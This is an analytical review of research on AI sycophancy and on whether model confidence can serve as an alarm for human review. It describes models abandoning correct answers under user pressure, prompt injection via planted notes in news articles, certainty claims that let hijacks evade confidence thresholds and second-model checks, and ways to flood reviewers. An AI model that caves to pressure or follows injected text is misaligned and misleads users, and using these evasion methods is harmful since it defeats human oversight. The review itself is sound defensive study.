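Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether models give in more easily when they are unsure. They asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions, usually 100 times each, and checked whether each model always gave the same answer. Each model then answered a shorter version of the question, and the team suggested an additional option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to that option, averaged across all seven.

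| Questions | Switched when all samples had agreed | Switched when they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The effect varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer on 7% of the economics questions it had answered unanimously and 77% of the others. For Olmo 3.1 32B on business questions, the two rates were nearly equal, at 4.9% and 4.6%.

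Checking the model's confidence before the user objects would miss most of the switches on economics questions. GPT-5.4's answers were unanimous on about 90% of these questions. It switched on 5.5% of those and 21.9% of the rest, so about 70% of its switches came from questions where its answers had been unanimous. Even for Llama, about two thirds of switches came from such questions, because it was unsure on only about 4% of questions.

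Guo, Yan and colleagues call switching after unanimous answers "pure sycophancy", which may be too strong. Their main test only asked the model to consider another option, so it applied little pressure. Models also change their answers without pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured this by writing a verdict for the model, then adding a neutral message. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B reversed the verdict with an average probability of 0.46. A finished assistant would probably be more stable, but a test of social pressure still needs a baseline that shows how often the model switches after a neutral message.

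Other studies support the link between sycophancy and doubt by comparing easier and harder questions. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that eight models almost always kept to well-established facts, but gave in more often when the user's claim was harder to refute. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked models to prove false theorems adapted from competition problems. GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 21.5% of the false theorems whose true version it could prove, and for 47.7% of those whose true version it couldn't. Whether the model could prove the true version made little difference for two of the ten models, GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.

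*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found that the form of pressure mattered very little. Models adopted the user's answer 15.0% of the time after plain repetition, and slightly less often after fallacies or emotional appeals. By contrast, Guo, Yan and colleagues found that models generally switched more when the suggestion came from an expert. This may be because a claim of expertise can be evidence that the suggestion is correct.

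Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, compared a model's behaviour with Bayes' rule. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told it that another, fictitious model with a stated accuracy had chosen the other option. Under Bayes' rule, Gemma should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the other model's accuracy. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it switched much more readily than the rule implies.

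| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time provides no information. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma still usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its confidence in its own was above 0.77. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice changed it by nearly the right amount. With only two options, all the confidence Gemma lost in its own answer went to the adviser's, so it switched too easily and was then too confident in its new answer. The adviser was presented as a machine, so a tendency to please users can't be the whole explanation.

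### Confidence after the model gives in

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) added a false expert opinion to 1,302 multiple-choice questions and measured how each option's probability changed. GPT-4 adopted the false answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. The probability of the false answer rose by an average of 0.69, while that of the right answer fell by 0.51. If these averages cover all the questions, GPT-4 clearly favored the false answers it adopted. Their average probability must have been at least about 0.74, because an answer it didn't choose should have had no more than 0.5.

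The two averages don't establish Celebi and colleagues' claim that models often defend the false answer with more confidence than they had in the right one. Confidence in the false answer rose more than confidence in the right answer fell, partly because the false answer also gained probability from the other two wrong options. To predict whether an alarm would go off, we would need to compare GPT-4's top probabilities with and without the expert opinion. Newer models were much harder to sway, and GPT-5 adopted the false answer only 4% of the time.

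The result can also depend on the kind of confidence measured. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared several measures on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. One was the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. When the model gave up a right answer for a user's wrong one, this probability fell by an average of 0.85, so it averaged at most 0.15 afterwards. An alarm based on it would probably have caught most of these errors. The probability also barely moved when the user agreed or asked again, so ordinary follow-up messages should cause few extra false alarms. This is the most encouraging result for an alarm against sycophancy, though it comes from one small model and 200 trivia questions.

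The other measures would have been less useful. The average probability of the words in the answer often rose after a follow-up message. The model usually copied the user's suggested answer word for word, and words already in the conversation may be easier to predict. Tran cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that this probability can rise when persuasion changes a right answer to a wrong one. Self-reported confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user had supplied the right answer and accuracy was rising. An alarm based on self-reported confidence could go off just after a user had corrected a mistake.

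Petrov and colleagues found a similar disagreement in Qwen3-4B. It reported more confidence when it "proved" a false theorem than when it resisted, but its token probabilities were slightly lower. Among the other models, Qwen3-235B also reported more confidence in its sycophantic proofs, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 reported less, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no difference. No model's self-reported confidence separated the two kinds of response with an AUROC above 0.75. The team tested token probabilities only on Qwen3-4B, where they did worse than self-reports. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a confidence threshold strict enough to remove the sycophantic proofs would also discard many correct solutions.

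Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, finding that estimates of a model's uncertainty were usually as accurate after a user's suggestion as before, and often more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

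But like calibration, the Brier score can improve without making errors easier to find. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. If wrong suggestions cut its accuracy to 20% and it always reports 20%, the score improves to 0.16, even though its confidence is still the same for every answer. Something like this could have happened here, because Sicilia and colleagues refitted the conversion from raw scores to probabilities whenever they changed how often users were right. After suggestions on factual questions, the resulting estimates explained only 2–6.5% of the variation in whether answers were correct.

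Their improved method also accounts for whether the user made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. On the same questions, this raised the figure to between 5% and 13%. The method helped when users' stated confidence matched how often they were right, but the results were inconclusive when the two didn't match. This fits the odds example, in which the model's score lacks information about how reliable the user is.

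### Training a model to agree

Training a model to agree with people could also damage its calibration even when no user is applying pressure. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions, the model's expected calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before the training. A difference that large would arise by chance fairly often (*p* = 0.38), so the result is not clear evidence of damage, despite the paper's title.

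The experiment also does not show that such training is harmless. Before training, the model corrected the planted wrong answer in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance may have limited the effect. The questions also contained no user opinions, so the test provides little evidence about the model's confidence when a user presses it to agree.

### Drift without an opinion from the user

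A model's confidence can change during a conversation even if the user never expresses a view. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, studied how confidence changes when a model builds on its own earlier answers. This differs from sycophancy because the user asks only neutral questions, such as a request for more detail. Over five turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's self-reported confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Most of the change was on open-ended questions, where confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The study is weak evidence about any of the three models because it used only 15 questions per model, five of them open-ended.

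Kumaran and colleagues found a larger effect in the opposite direction. When Gemma could see its first answer, its confidence in that answer was 0.21 higher, although it had learned nothing new. It also switched answers 39% of the time when given opposing advice, compared with 85% when its first answer was hidden. The two experiments differ in the model, the kind of confidence and the number of turns, so they don't contradict each other.

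Once a model has adopted a user's wrong answer, that answer is part of the conversation, and the model may become more confident in it simply because it is there. This could make an early mistake harder to catch. Petrov and colleagues found something similar when they made a false theorem look like the model's own earlier work, which increased the rate of false proofs by up to 15.6 percentage points. But a model doesn't always accept an answer presented as its own. When Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one, the model changed the wrong answer about three quarters of the time.

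### The person who receives the alarm

In an ordinary conversation, a low-confidence warning often goes to the user whose opinion swayed the model, and that user may already be too confident to take it seriously. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Rathje, Ye and colleagues whose title gives its main finding, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Bhalla and Gligorić, related work, including Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), shows that sycophantic models can make users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

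Counting the same evidence twice could produce this effect. Suppose a user is 75% sure of a claim, which is odds of 3 to 1. The model agrees, and the user thinks the model is four times as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false. The user's odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the model agreed only because the user had stated the opinion, its agreement is not evidence for the claim, and the user should still be 75% sure.

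Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants on how sycophancy affects people's views of their own disputes. Some participants received replies that endorsed their behaviour and others received replies that did not. According to Celebi and colleagues, the endorsements made people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Even so, people trusted the sycophantic assistants more, which could make them less likely to question an answer even after a warning.

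An independent reviewer might not notice that a user's suggestion has swayed a model's explanation. Sicilia and colleagues asked annotators how likely a model's explanations were to change their minds, without telling them that some of the explanations followed a wrong suggestion from a user. The annotators rated those explanations about the same as the others. Only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned the user's suggestion. When the annotators could also see the model's confidence, they tended to find the swayed explanations less convincing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

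It would help to show the reviewer how the model answers the same question without the user's opinion. The opinion is usually in the conversation, so software could remove it and ask the model again. This is harder with an altered photograph, because the reviewer can seldom recover the original. If the model's answer changes without the opinion, the reviewer can check whether the user gave it a good reason to change.

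## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted under attack

Many providers reveal only the text their models write, so an overseer who wants a confidence score often has to ask the model for one. In the sycophancy experiments, one model's self-reports and token probabilities moved in opposite directions, which is some reason for caution. A model writes its confidence the same way it writes its answer, so text that changes the answer can also change the stated confidence.

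### A number the model writes

To fill in the number in a phrase like "Confidence: 80%", a model computes a logit for each possible number, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models to report their confidence by giving the highest probability to the number that best matches whether their answer is correct. But anything in the prompt that changes these logits can also change the number.

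Suppose the only likely numbers are 90, with a logit of 2, and 60, with a logit of 1.5. Their probabilities are 62% and 38%, and a model that always picks the most likely token writes 90. If some added text raises the logit of 60 by 0.4, the model still writes 90. If the text raises it by 1, the probabilities swap and the model writes 60. The reported number then drops by 30 points, while the probability-weighted average of the two numbers drops only from 79 to 71. A small change in the prompt can therefore leave self-reported confidence the same, and a slightly larger one can shift it much more than it shifts the weighted average.

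### An internal state, a habit or an instruction

A faithful confidence report would depend on some internal state of the model, and there is good evidence that such a state exists. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested how well a model's hidden states predict the confidence number it reports. The hidden state just before the answer explained only about 20% of the variation in that number and had no causal effect on it. The hidden state just after the answer explained about 75%. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than simply reading off the probabilities that produced the answer.

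That evaluation may concern the model's commitment to its answer rather than the answer's correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the model's internal state after answering already encoded whether it would later stand by the answer or abstain. The activation directions for this decision and for correctness were nearly at right angles, so moving along one barely changed the other. A confidence report could therefore reflect this state accurately and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

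Some stated confidence scores look habitual. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of exactly 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one benchmark, although every model in that experiment got fewer than half of the questions right. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) removed the words of a question one at a time, starting with the most important. Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 changed their answers increasingly often, but their average confidence stayed within 15 percentage points of its starting value, even with most of the question missing. The models' scores were distributed much like the percentages in Reddit phrases such as "90% sure", so Obadinma and Zhu suggest that the models copy people's tendency to exaggerate.

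Instructions in the prompt can also change a model's stated confidence. When Obadinma and Zhu added a request for low confidence to the user's question, Llama-3-8B's average confidence fell from about 87% to 26%, and GPT-3.5's from about 95% to 32%. A phrase claiming complete certainty raised GPT-3.5's average by 28 points, to 97%, when the model also had to give a confidence for each step of its reasoning. The same phrase raised the average by only about one point when placed in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Across all the phrases tested, GPT-3.5 changed an average of only 9% of its correct answers.

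These explanations are compatible. A model may evaluate its answer internally, report high numbers by habit and still write a different number when told to. An overseer who sees "95%" can't tell which of these produced it.

### Self-reports and token probabilities without an attacker

Even without manipulation, a model's self-reported confidence is often much too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models and found that their average self-reported confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same questions. Gemma-3-4B, which was right 16% of the time, had an expected calibration error of 0.78 for self-reports and 0.50 for token probabilities, so both were poorly calibrated, but the self-reports were worse.

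An alarm can still work when a model is overconfident, as long as wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Self-reported confidence is usually also worse than token probabilities at separating the two. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, the AUROC for this separation was 0.51 to 0.68 for self-reported numbers and 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token probabilities, across two benchmarks and four models without a reasoning stage.

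Kim and Kang show that whether self-reports or token probabilities perform better can depend on the prompt in which the probabilities are measured. Self-reports had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probabilities for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question, and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. An alarm normally uses the probabilities from that original prompt, where they outperform self-reports. Kim and Kang recommend setting the alarm's threshold in the same prompt, since a threshold chosen in another context doesn't transfer.

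Models also rated their confidence in answers from other sources. They gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same rating in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got a higher rating in 22%. Asking a model to check an attacker's answer may therefore reveal little if the answer is plausible.

A model may also fail to act on the confidence it reports. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, which gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts a penalty for a wrong one. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.91 when the penalty is 10 points, or 0.99 when it is 100. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty, and telling them to use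 their confidence in the decision made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the cutoff outside the models, using the confidence the models reported. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. This is a good argument for putting the threshold in separate software. But all ten models still scored below zero, and a system that never answered would score exactly zero.

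This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that self-reports predict whether a model will stand by its answer, because the two experiments measured different things. Self-reports can predict which answers a model would withhold, even if raising the penalty doesn't make it withhold more answers.

### Attacks designed to lower the number

Obadinma and Zhu ran the most extensive test of self-reported confidence under attack. They used questions from medical exams (MedMCQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and true-or-false questions that need multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA). They measured confidence in four ways: asking for it directly, asking after step-by-step reasoning, asking for a separate confidence for each step, and averaging it over three sampled answers. Most tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All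 four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

Obadinma and Zhu tested some attacks that slightly reworded the input while roughly preserving its meaning, and others that added text to the system prompt that would affect every later question. They designed all of them to lower the model's stated confidence, so the results show that an attacker can change it, but not that manipulation tends to raise it.

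The headline result, a fall in average confidence of up to 30%, comes from adding text to the system prompt of Llama-3-8B. The added text lowered the model's confidence on TruthfulQA by 29.5 points when it reasoned step by step. Random words related to confidence, used as a control, lowered it by 1.3 points. The effect was usually much smaller. The table shows the average fall across all three sets of questions and four ways of asking.

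| Text added to the system prompt | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words about confidence | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Words chosen to lower confidence | 10.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Readable sentences chosen to lower confidence | 3.4 points | 6.7 points |

Two of the attacks that reworded the user's question lowered average confidence by 5.8 and 7.6 points. They lowered confidence on only 29% and 43% of questions, but by about 18 points when they did. A drop that large could take an answer from 90% to below a threshold of 80%. On the two larger models, the average drop was between 4 and 7 points.

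The attacks also changed many answers, including up to 100% of those that had been right. But one of the settings that reached 100% was Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step on TruthfulQA, where the published percentages imply that it had answered only about seven of 200 questions correctly. As a control, random words were added to the system prompt. They changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's right answers, while words chosen to lower confidence changed 56%. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 6% and 7%. Much of the change in answers therefore seems to come from the models' general instability.

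Confidence was easier to lower when it started lower. On TruthfulQA, one rewording attack reduced GPT-3.5's average confidence only from 94.7% to 94.4% when the model gave its confidence directly, but from 69.5% to 62.4% when it gave a confidence for each step. This creates a trade-off for anyone designing an alarm. Confidence that is nearly always 95% is hard to manipulate but is little help in identifying wrong answers, while a method that produces more varied confidence is also easier to manipulate.

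The attacks could also move a model's self-reported confidence and its top probability in opposite directions. When Obadinma and Zhu added typing errors to StrategyQA questions, Llama-3-8B's average self-reported confidence fell from 43% to 20%, while its top probability rose from 92% to 96%. An alarm for low confidence would have gone off more often if it used self-reports, and probably less often if it used the top probability.

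### Attacks that ignore confidence

Most attackers want to change the model's answer, so a test with text altered for that purpose may be more relevant. Obadinma and Zhu used film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge whether a review was positive. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3%, but its average self-reported confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%. Across both models and all four ways of asking, average confidence never fell by more than 5 points, and in one case it rose slightly.

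These averages don't show whether an alarm would work, because they include the reviews that GPT-3.5 still judged correctly. If the whole 2.3-point fall came from the 13.7% of answers that became wrong, confidence in those answers fell by about 17 points, to roughly 76%. An alarm that goes off below 80% might then catch many of them. If confidence fell equally for every answer, it was still about 90% for the wrong ones, and the alarm would miss most of them.

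### Defences that changed the number themselves

Obadinma and Zhu tested common jailbreak defences against the readable sentences in the system prompt. One defence has another model paraphrase the prompt in the hope of removing the attack's effect. It made the drop in confidence much larger on MedMCQA, where Llama-3-8B gave its confidence directly. The attack alone lowered average confidence by 0.9 points, but after paraphrasing, confidence was 34.5 points below its original level.

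Paraphrasing also raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence on unattacked StrategyQA prompts by 24.8 points. A threshold chosen on the original prompts would no longer give the expected false alarm rate, and some low-confidence answers might not set off the alarm.

SmoothLLM, another defence, makes several copies of the prompt with random character changes and combines the results. It altered the reported confidence for 72% to 100% of harmless prompts. This range overstates the disruption, because an average over several copies will nearly always differ a little from a single number. SmoothLLM also did little to undo the attack.

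Filters did no better. One filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. With its threshold set to let all normal prompts through, in eight of nine tests it caught fewer than half of the prompts on which the attack had lowered confidence. LLM-Guard, which looked for gibberish, caught none of these prompts in five of the nine tests and all of them in one. Both filters have trouble detecting attacks written in readable sentences, which look like ordinary text.

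Asking for the answer and the confidence in separate queries brought little benefit, and neither did replacing numbers with phrases such as "very certain".

### Silencing the alarm and flooding the reviewers

An attacker who can raise a model's self-reported confidence can keep a low-confidence alarm from going off. Obadinma and Zhu note that there is less room to raise confidence than to lower it, because models are already very confident. This does little to protect the alarm, because the attacker only needs to push one doubtful answer over the threshold, not raise the average. If the threshold is 80%, raising confidence in a single answer from 70% to 85% is enough.

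An attacker can instead flood the reviewers by lowering the model's confidence on harmless inputs. Suppose the 535 alarms in the earlier example, 40 of them from manipulated inputs, all arrive in one day, and reviewers can check 600 cases that day. If the attacker sets off another 1,000 alarms on harmless inputs, reviewers who choose at random from the 1,535 will reach only about 16 of the 40 manipulated cases. They may reach none if they start with the least confident answers and the attacker has made confidence lowest on the harmless inputs.

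Lowering the threshold would shorten the queue but would also let more manipulated answers through without review. Text in a shared system prompt is a particular concern because it could lower confidence for every user of an application at once. None of the experiments measured the effect on actual reviewers, so the size of this risk is uncertain.

Lowering a model's confidence can also hide important outputs when people review only the high-confidence ones. Obadinma and Zhu imagine a lawyer who looks closely only at past cases that a model rates as relevant with high confidence. Someone who alters the database to lower that confidence could make the lawyer miss important cases.

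### Whether to show users the number

Confidence estimates can help people assess risk and catch errors, as Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) point out in *Confidence Elicitation*. But studies that Obadinma and Zhu cite found that people rely too much on overconfident systems, and that a few right answers given with low confidence can cause a lasting loss of trust. An attack that only lowers a model's stated confidence could therefore make the system less useful even if every answer stays right.

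Showing a model's stated confidence also creates a security risk. Obadinma and Zhu, as well as Formento and colleagues, found that attackers can use it to guide their search for inputs that produce wrong answers.

Hiding a model's confidence from everyone would usually do more harm than good. Honest users would lose useful information, and attackers who can converse freely with the model could still ask how sure it is. Hiding it makes more sense for a system that returns only a label, especially one that screens content for abuse, where users need the number less and attackers have more to gain from it.

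If an operator shows users a confidence number, it would be safer to base the alarm on a separate score that users can't see. The number users see should also be calibrated, because a model that reports 90% confidence on questions it gets right 20% of the time will mislead them even when no one is attacking it.

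## Confidence alarms tested against prompt injection

In autumn 2026 several teams tested confidence alarms directly. Measuring how manipulation changes a model's confidence does not show whether an alarm would go off. The teams planted text in the material a model reads, set a confidence threshold and counted the wrong answers that the alarm would not have flagged for review. The alarm missed almost every hijack in one experiment, but in another it would have caught every harmful request that got through.

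### Models that return only a decision

Most of these tests used typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. Unlike a conventional classifier, whose labels are fixed in training, a typed decision model lets the caller supply new options with every request. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, add that the probabilities are the product, because developers expect their software to compare them with a threshold and not just use the top answer.

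TypeSafe AI released JEV, the best-known typed decision model, on 15 September 2026. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September. Most of the methods behind these models are older, and researchers have long read label probabilities from ordinary language models. The early studies did not show that the new format makes a model more accurate. Findings about typed decision models may therefore also apply to an ordinary language model that answers with a single letter.

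The format makes an alarm much easier to test. Every answer comes with a probability for the whole answer, not just for the next word. An attack succeeds if the model switches to a wrong label, so nobody has to judge whether text is harmful. JEV is also cheap, at $0.042 per million input tokens, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent it more than a million queries for *JevAdvBench*. Developers were already building services around confidence thresholds. In a banking example from TypeSafe's documentation, software approves a transfer if JEV's confidence is above 0.9 and defers the decision if it is below 0.5.

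According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe trains JEV to be calibrated. But calibration does not stop an attacker from choosing inputs that a model gets confidently wrong.

JEV's confidence is not quite the same as its top probability. For a question with *n* options and a top probability of *p*, it is

confidence = (*np* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

This formula gives 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a top probability of 0.85 with four options and 0.90 with two. Questions that ask JEV to rate something on a scale use a different formula, which also accounts for how far the probability is spread from the most likely level.

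### A planted note in a news article

Yao and colleagues had five systems sort news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Two were typed decision models, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and a small open model called open-bosun. Two were general language models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, which answered with an option letter. The fifth was an NLI encoder, an older kind of classifier that scores how well a text supports each label. The researchers ran open-bosun and the NLI encoder themselves and reached the other three through a provider's interface.

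The attacker's target for each of 200 articles was a wrong topic picked at random. Five kinds of planted text named this topic, and each was placed in three positions, making 15 attacked versions of every article. The systems labelled 78–90% of the clean articles correctly, and the planted text hijacked 15–54% of the attacked versions, depending on the system. None of the prompts told the systems to disregard instructions inside an article, so a more careful deployment might have had fewer hijacks.

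Low confidence separated hijacked answers from clean ones well on four systems. The AUROC was 0.90 for both gpt-6-luna and the NLI encoder, 0.87 for Kimi-K3 and 0.86 for Qwen3.8-Flash. For open-bosun it was 0.55, not clearly better than guessing.

The team then tested an alarm on 200 new articles. They set its threshold using 100 separate clean articles, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of clean answers. In the earlier sports example, a plain planted note changed gpt-6-luna's answer from Sports, with confidence 1.00, to World, with confidence 0.80. That confidence is lower than for most clean answers, but the alarm would not have gone off because the threshold was between 0.62 and 0.70, depending on the system.

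The table shows the results for the three systems the team accessed through a provider, first with this plain note and then with a version that added a claim of certainty.

| System | False alarms | Hijacked by plain note | Hijacks missed, plain note | Hijacked with claim of certainty | Hijacks missed, claim of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 4% | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 4% | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
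| Qwen3.8-Flash | 4% | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

With the plain note, the alarm missed between 50% and 70% of the hijacks, except on the NLI encoder and open-bosun, where it missed 87–97%. The total risk also depends on how often the note works. On gpt-6-luna, 40% of all attacked articles ended up with the attacker's label and no alarm, compared with 14% on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

The exact missed shares for the plain note are uncertain because the threshold depends on the few least confident answers among 100 clean articles, and the note hijacked only about 50 articles on Kimi-K3 and 40 on Qwen3.8-Flash. The 95% intervals for the three systems together span 21% to 100%. Yao and colleagues also chose the missed share as a measure after fixing their analysis plans. But they ran the plain note in three other experiments, which differed in the articles, the position of the note or the source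 of the threshold, and the missed share across all four was 42–76%.

The team also set the threshold on the clean versions of the hijacked articles, in case the calibration articles were harder than the hijacked ones and had pushed the threshold too low. The alarm still missed 62–98% of the hijacks.

### Text that claims certainty

The plain note was not designed to evade the alarm, but an attacker who suspects that someone is monitoring the model's confidence can try to raise it. Yao and colleagues found that one sentence was enough, written by hand without querying any of the models. The sentence described the attacker's label as certain and asked for full probability.

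On the three systems in the table, the median top probability of hijacked answers rose from 0.68–0.79 to 0.96–0.99. The alarm then missed 99–100% of the hijacks. The AUROC was still 0.70–0.79, because most clean answers had top probabilities even closer to 1.00.

The alarm also missed most hijacks when the additions to the note were weaker. It missed 67–92% when the note only asserted that the label was certain, and 80–92% when the note only asked for a confident answer. But the notes with added text may have hijacked different articles from the plain note, ones on which the model was easy to convince. The team therefore compared the notes on articles that the plain note had also hijacked. On gpt-6-luna and Kimi-K3, the alarm missed more of these hijacks when the note claimed certainty, so the claim itself made hijacks harder to catch. The difference was not clear on Qwen3.8-Flash.

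The interfaces for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash return only the five most likely tokens, so the team had to estimate some probabilities. The estimates hardly affect the results for the full sentence, but they matter more for the bare assertion of certainty on Kimi-K3. There, the share of attacked articles hijacked without an alarm falls from the reported 61% to 40% under the most cautious assumption. That is still far more than the 11% for the plain note under the same assumption.

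The effect resembles models' tendency to agree more with users who sound certain. In both cases, the model treats a claim that information is reliable as if it were evidence of reliability.

The attacker could also partly control how high the confidence went. Yao and colleagues raised the probability requested in the planted text from 0.5 to 1.0. Among articles hijacked at every level, the median probability of the attacker's label rose from 0.72 to 0.98 on gpt-6-luna, from 0.64 to 1.00 on Kimi-K3 and from 0.71 to 0.98 on Qwen3.8-Flash, although the Kimi-K3 figures come from only 16 articles. An alarm for suspiciously high confidence would probably fail too, because the attacker could request a more ordinary level.

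Lowering confidence in a correct answer was much harder. When the planted text included an instruction to give the right topic a probability of only 0.5, each of the three systems still gave that topic an average probability above 0.95. An attacker who wanted to flood reviewers with harmless articles would need a different method.

Accepting more false alarms didn't help either. Yao and colleagues selected a text for each system by testing candidates against that system's probabilities, then set the alarm to target a false alarm rate of 1%, 5% or 10%. At every setting, the attack hijacked the three provider-hosted systems on at least 99% of the attacked articles without setting off the alarm. The selected text was little better than the handwritten sentence on these systems, because that sentence already worked almost every time.

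On open-bosun, the selected text caused inversion. Hijacked answers had a median top probability of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for clean answers to the same articles. The AUROC was 0.20, and 0.16 when the team repeated the test on new articles. Inversion was possible because open-bosun's clean answers have lower top probabilities than those of gpt-6-luna and Kimi-K3, so a hijacked answer can exceed them. On those two models, typical clean answers already have a top probability of about 1.00, so even a hijacked answer at 0.99 falls slightly below most of them.

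### Asking a second model

If an attack can control one model's confidence, an overseer might ask a second model and review the cases where the two disagree. This works well when the models' mistakes are independent. Suppose two models each sort articles into four topics and misfile 10% of them, with each of the three wrong topics equally likely. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on the same wrong topic for only about 0.3% of articles (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3), so they will disagree on nearly every article that either one misfiles.

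Planted text removes the independence between two models because both read it. Yao and colleagues took the articles that one provider-hosted system misclassified when the planted note claimed certainty, and checked how the other two systems classified the same articles with the same note. Those two systems chose the attacker's topic 99–100% of the time.

Asking the same model again in different words also failed. When the team rephrased the question and shuffled the options, the model repeated the attacker's topic on every hijacked article. They then built an alarm that went off if the two answers differed or if confidence in the first was low. On Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, it missed 99–100% of the hijacks and gave false alarms on 4–6% of clean articles. They could not set it up on gpt-6-luna because its answers to the two phrasings differed on 7% of the clean calibration articles, above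 the 5% limit.

A third check asks the model a yes-or-no question about the label it has just chosen. In the sports example, gpt-6-luna gave World a probability of 0.80, then gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 when asked whether the article was about world news. The gap of 0.19 was about as informative as the 0.20 drop in confidence. On the news articles, this gap was never clearly better than low confidence at finding hijacks. It did better only for Qwen3.8-Flash on a harder task, sorting questions from Yahoo Answers, where its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.57 for low confidence.

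For agreement to be good evidence, at least one of the answers would have to come from material that the attacker could not write.

### A safety judge that became less confident

Li, Huang and colleagues got a much better result for the alarm. They used JEV as a safety judge to screen messages before an assistant answers them. JEV answers four yes-or-no questions about kinds of harm and rates how severe the harm would be. Software uses these answers to pass the message, block it or send it for review. The team assumed that a person would also see any message if JEV's confidence in its severity rating was below 0.7.

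Without an attack, JEV flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. The team then added a sentence designed to make complying with the request seem harmless, which weakened JEV's verdict on 19 of the 79. Twelve went from blocked to review, and seven passed. Only one of the 19 still had a confidence of at least 0.7, and that one was already going to review. The alarm would have caught all seven requests that passed, because their confidence was low.

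None of the 79 attempts produced a confident wrong pass from JEV, which is good evidence that this particular attack rarely does. There is weaker evidence about how often the alarm catches successful attacks, because only seven succeeded. An alarm that missed a third of successful attacks would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

It is also unclear how many of the seven passes were mistakes. The added sentence changed what the message asked for, and Li, Huang and colleagues point out that answering the changed request might do little harm. A reviewer who received these messages might have agreed with JEV.

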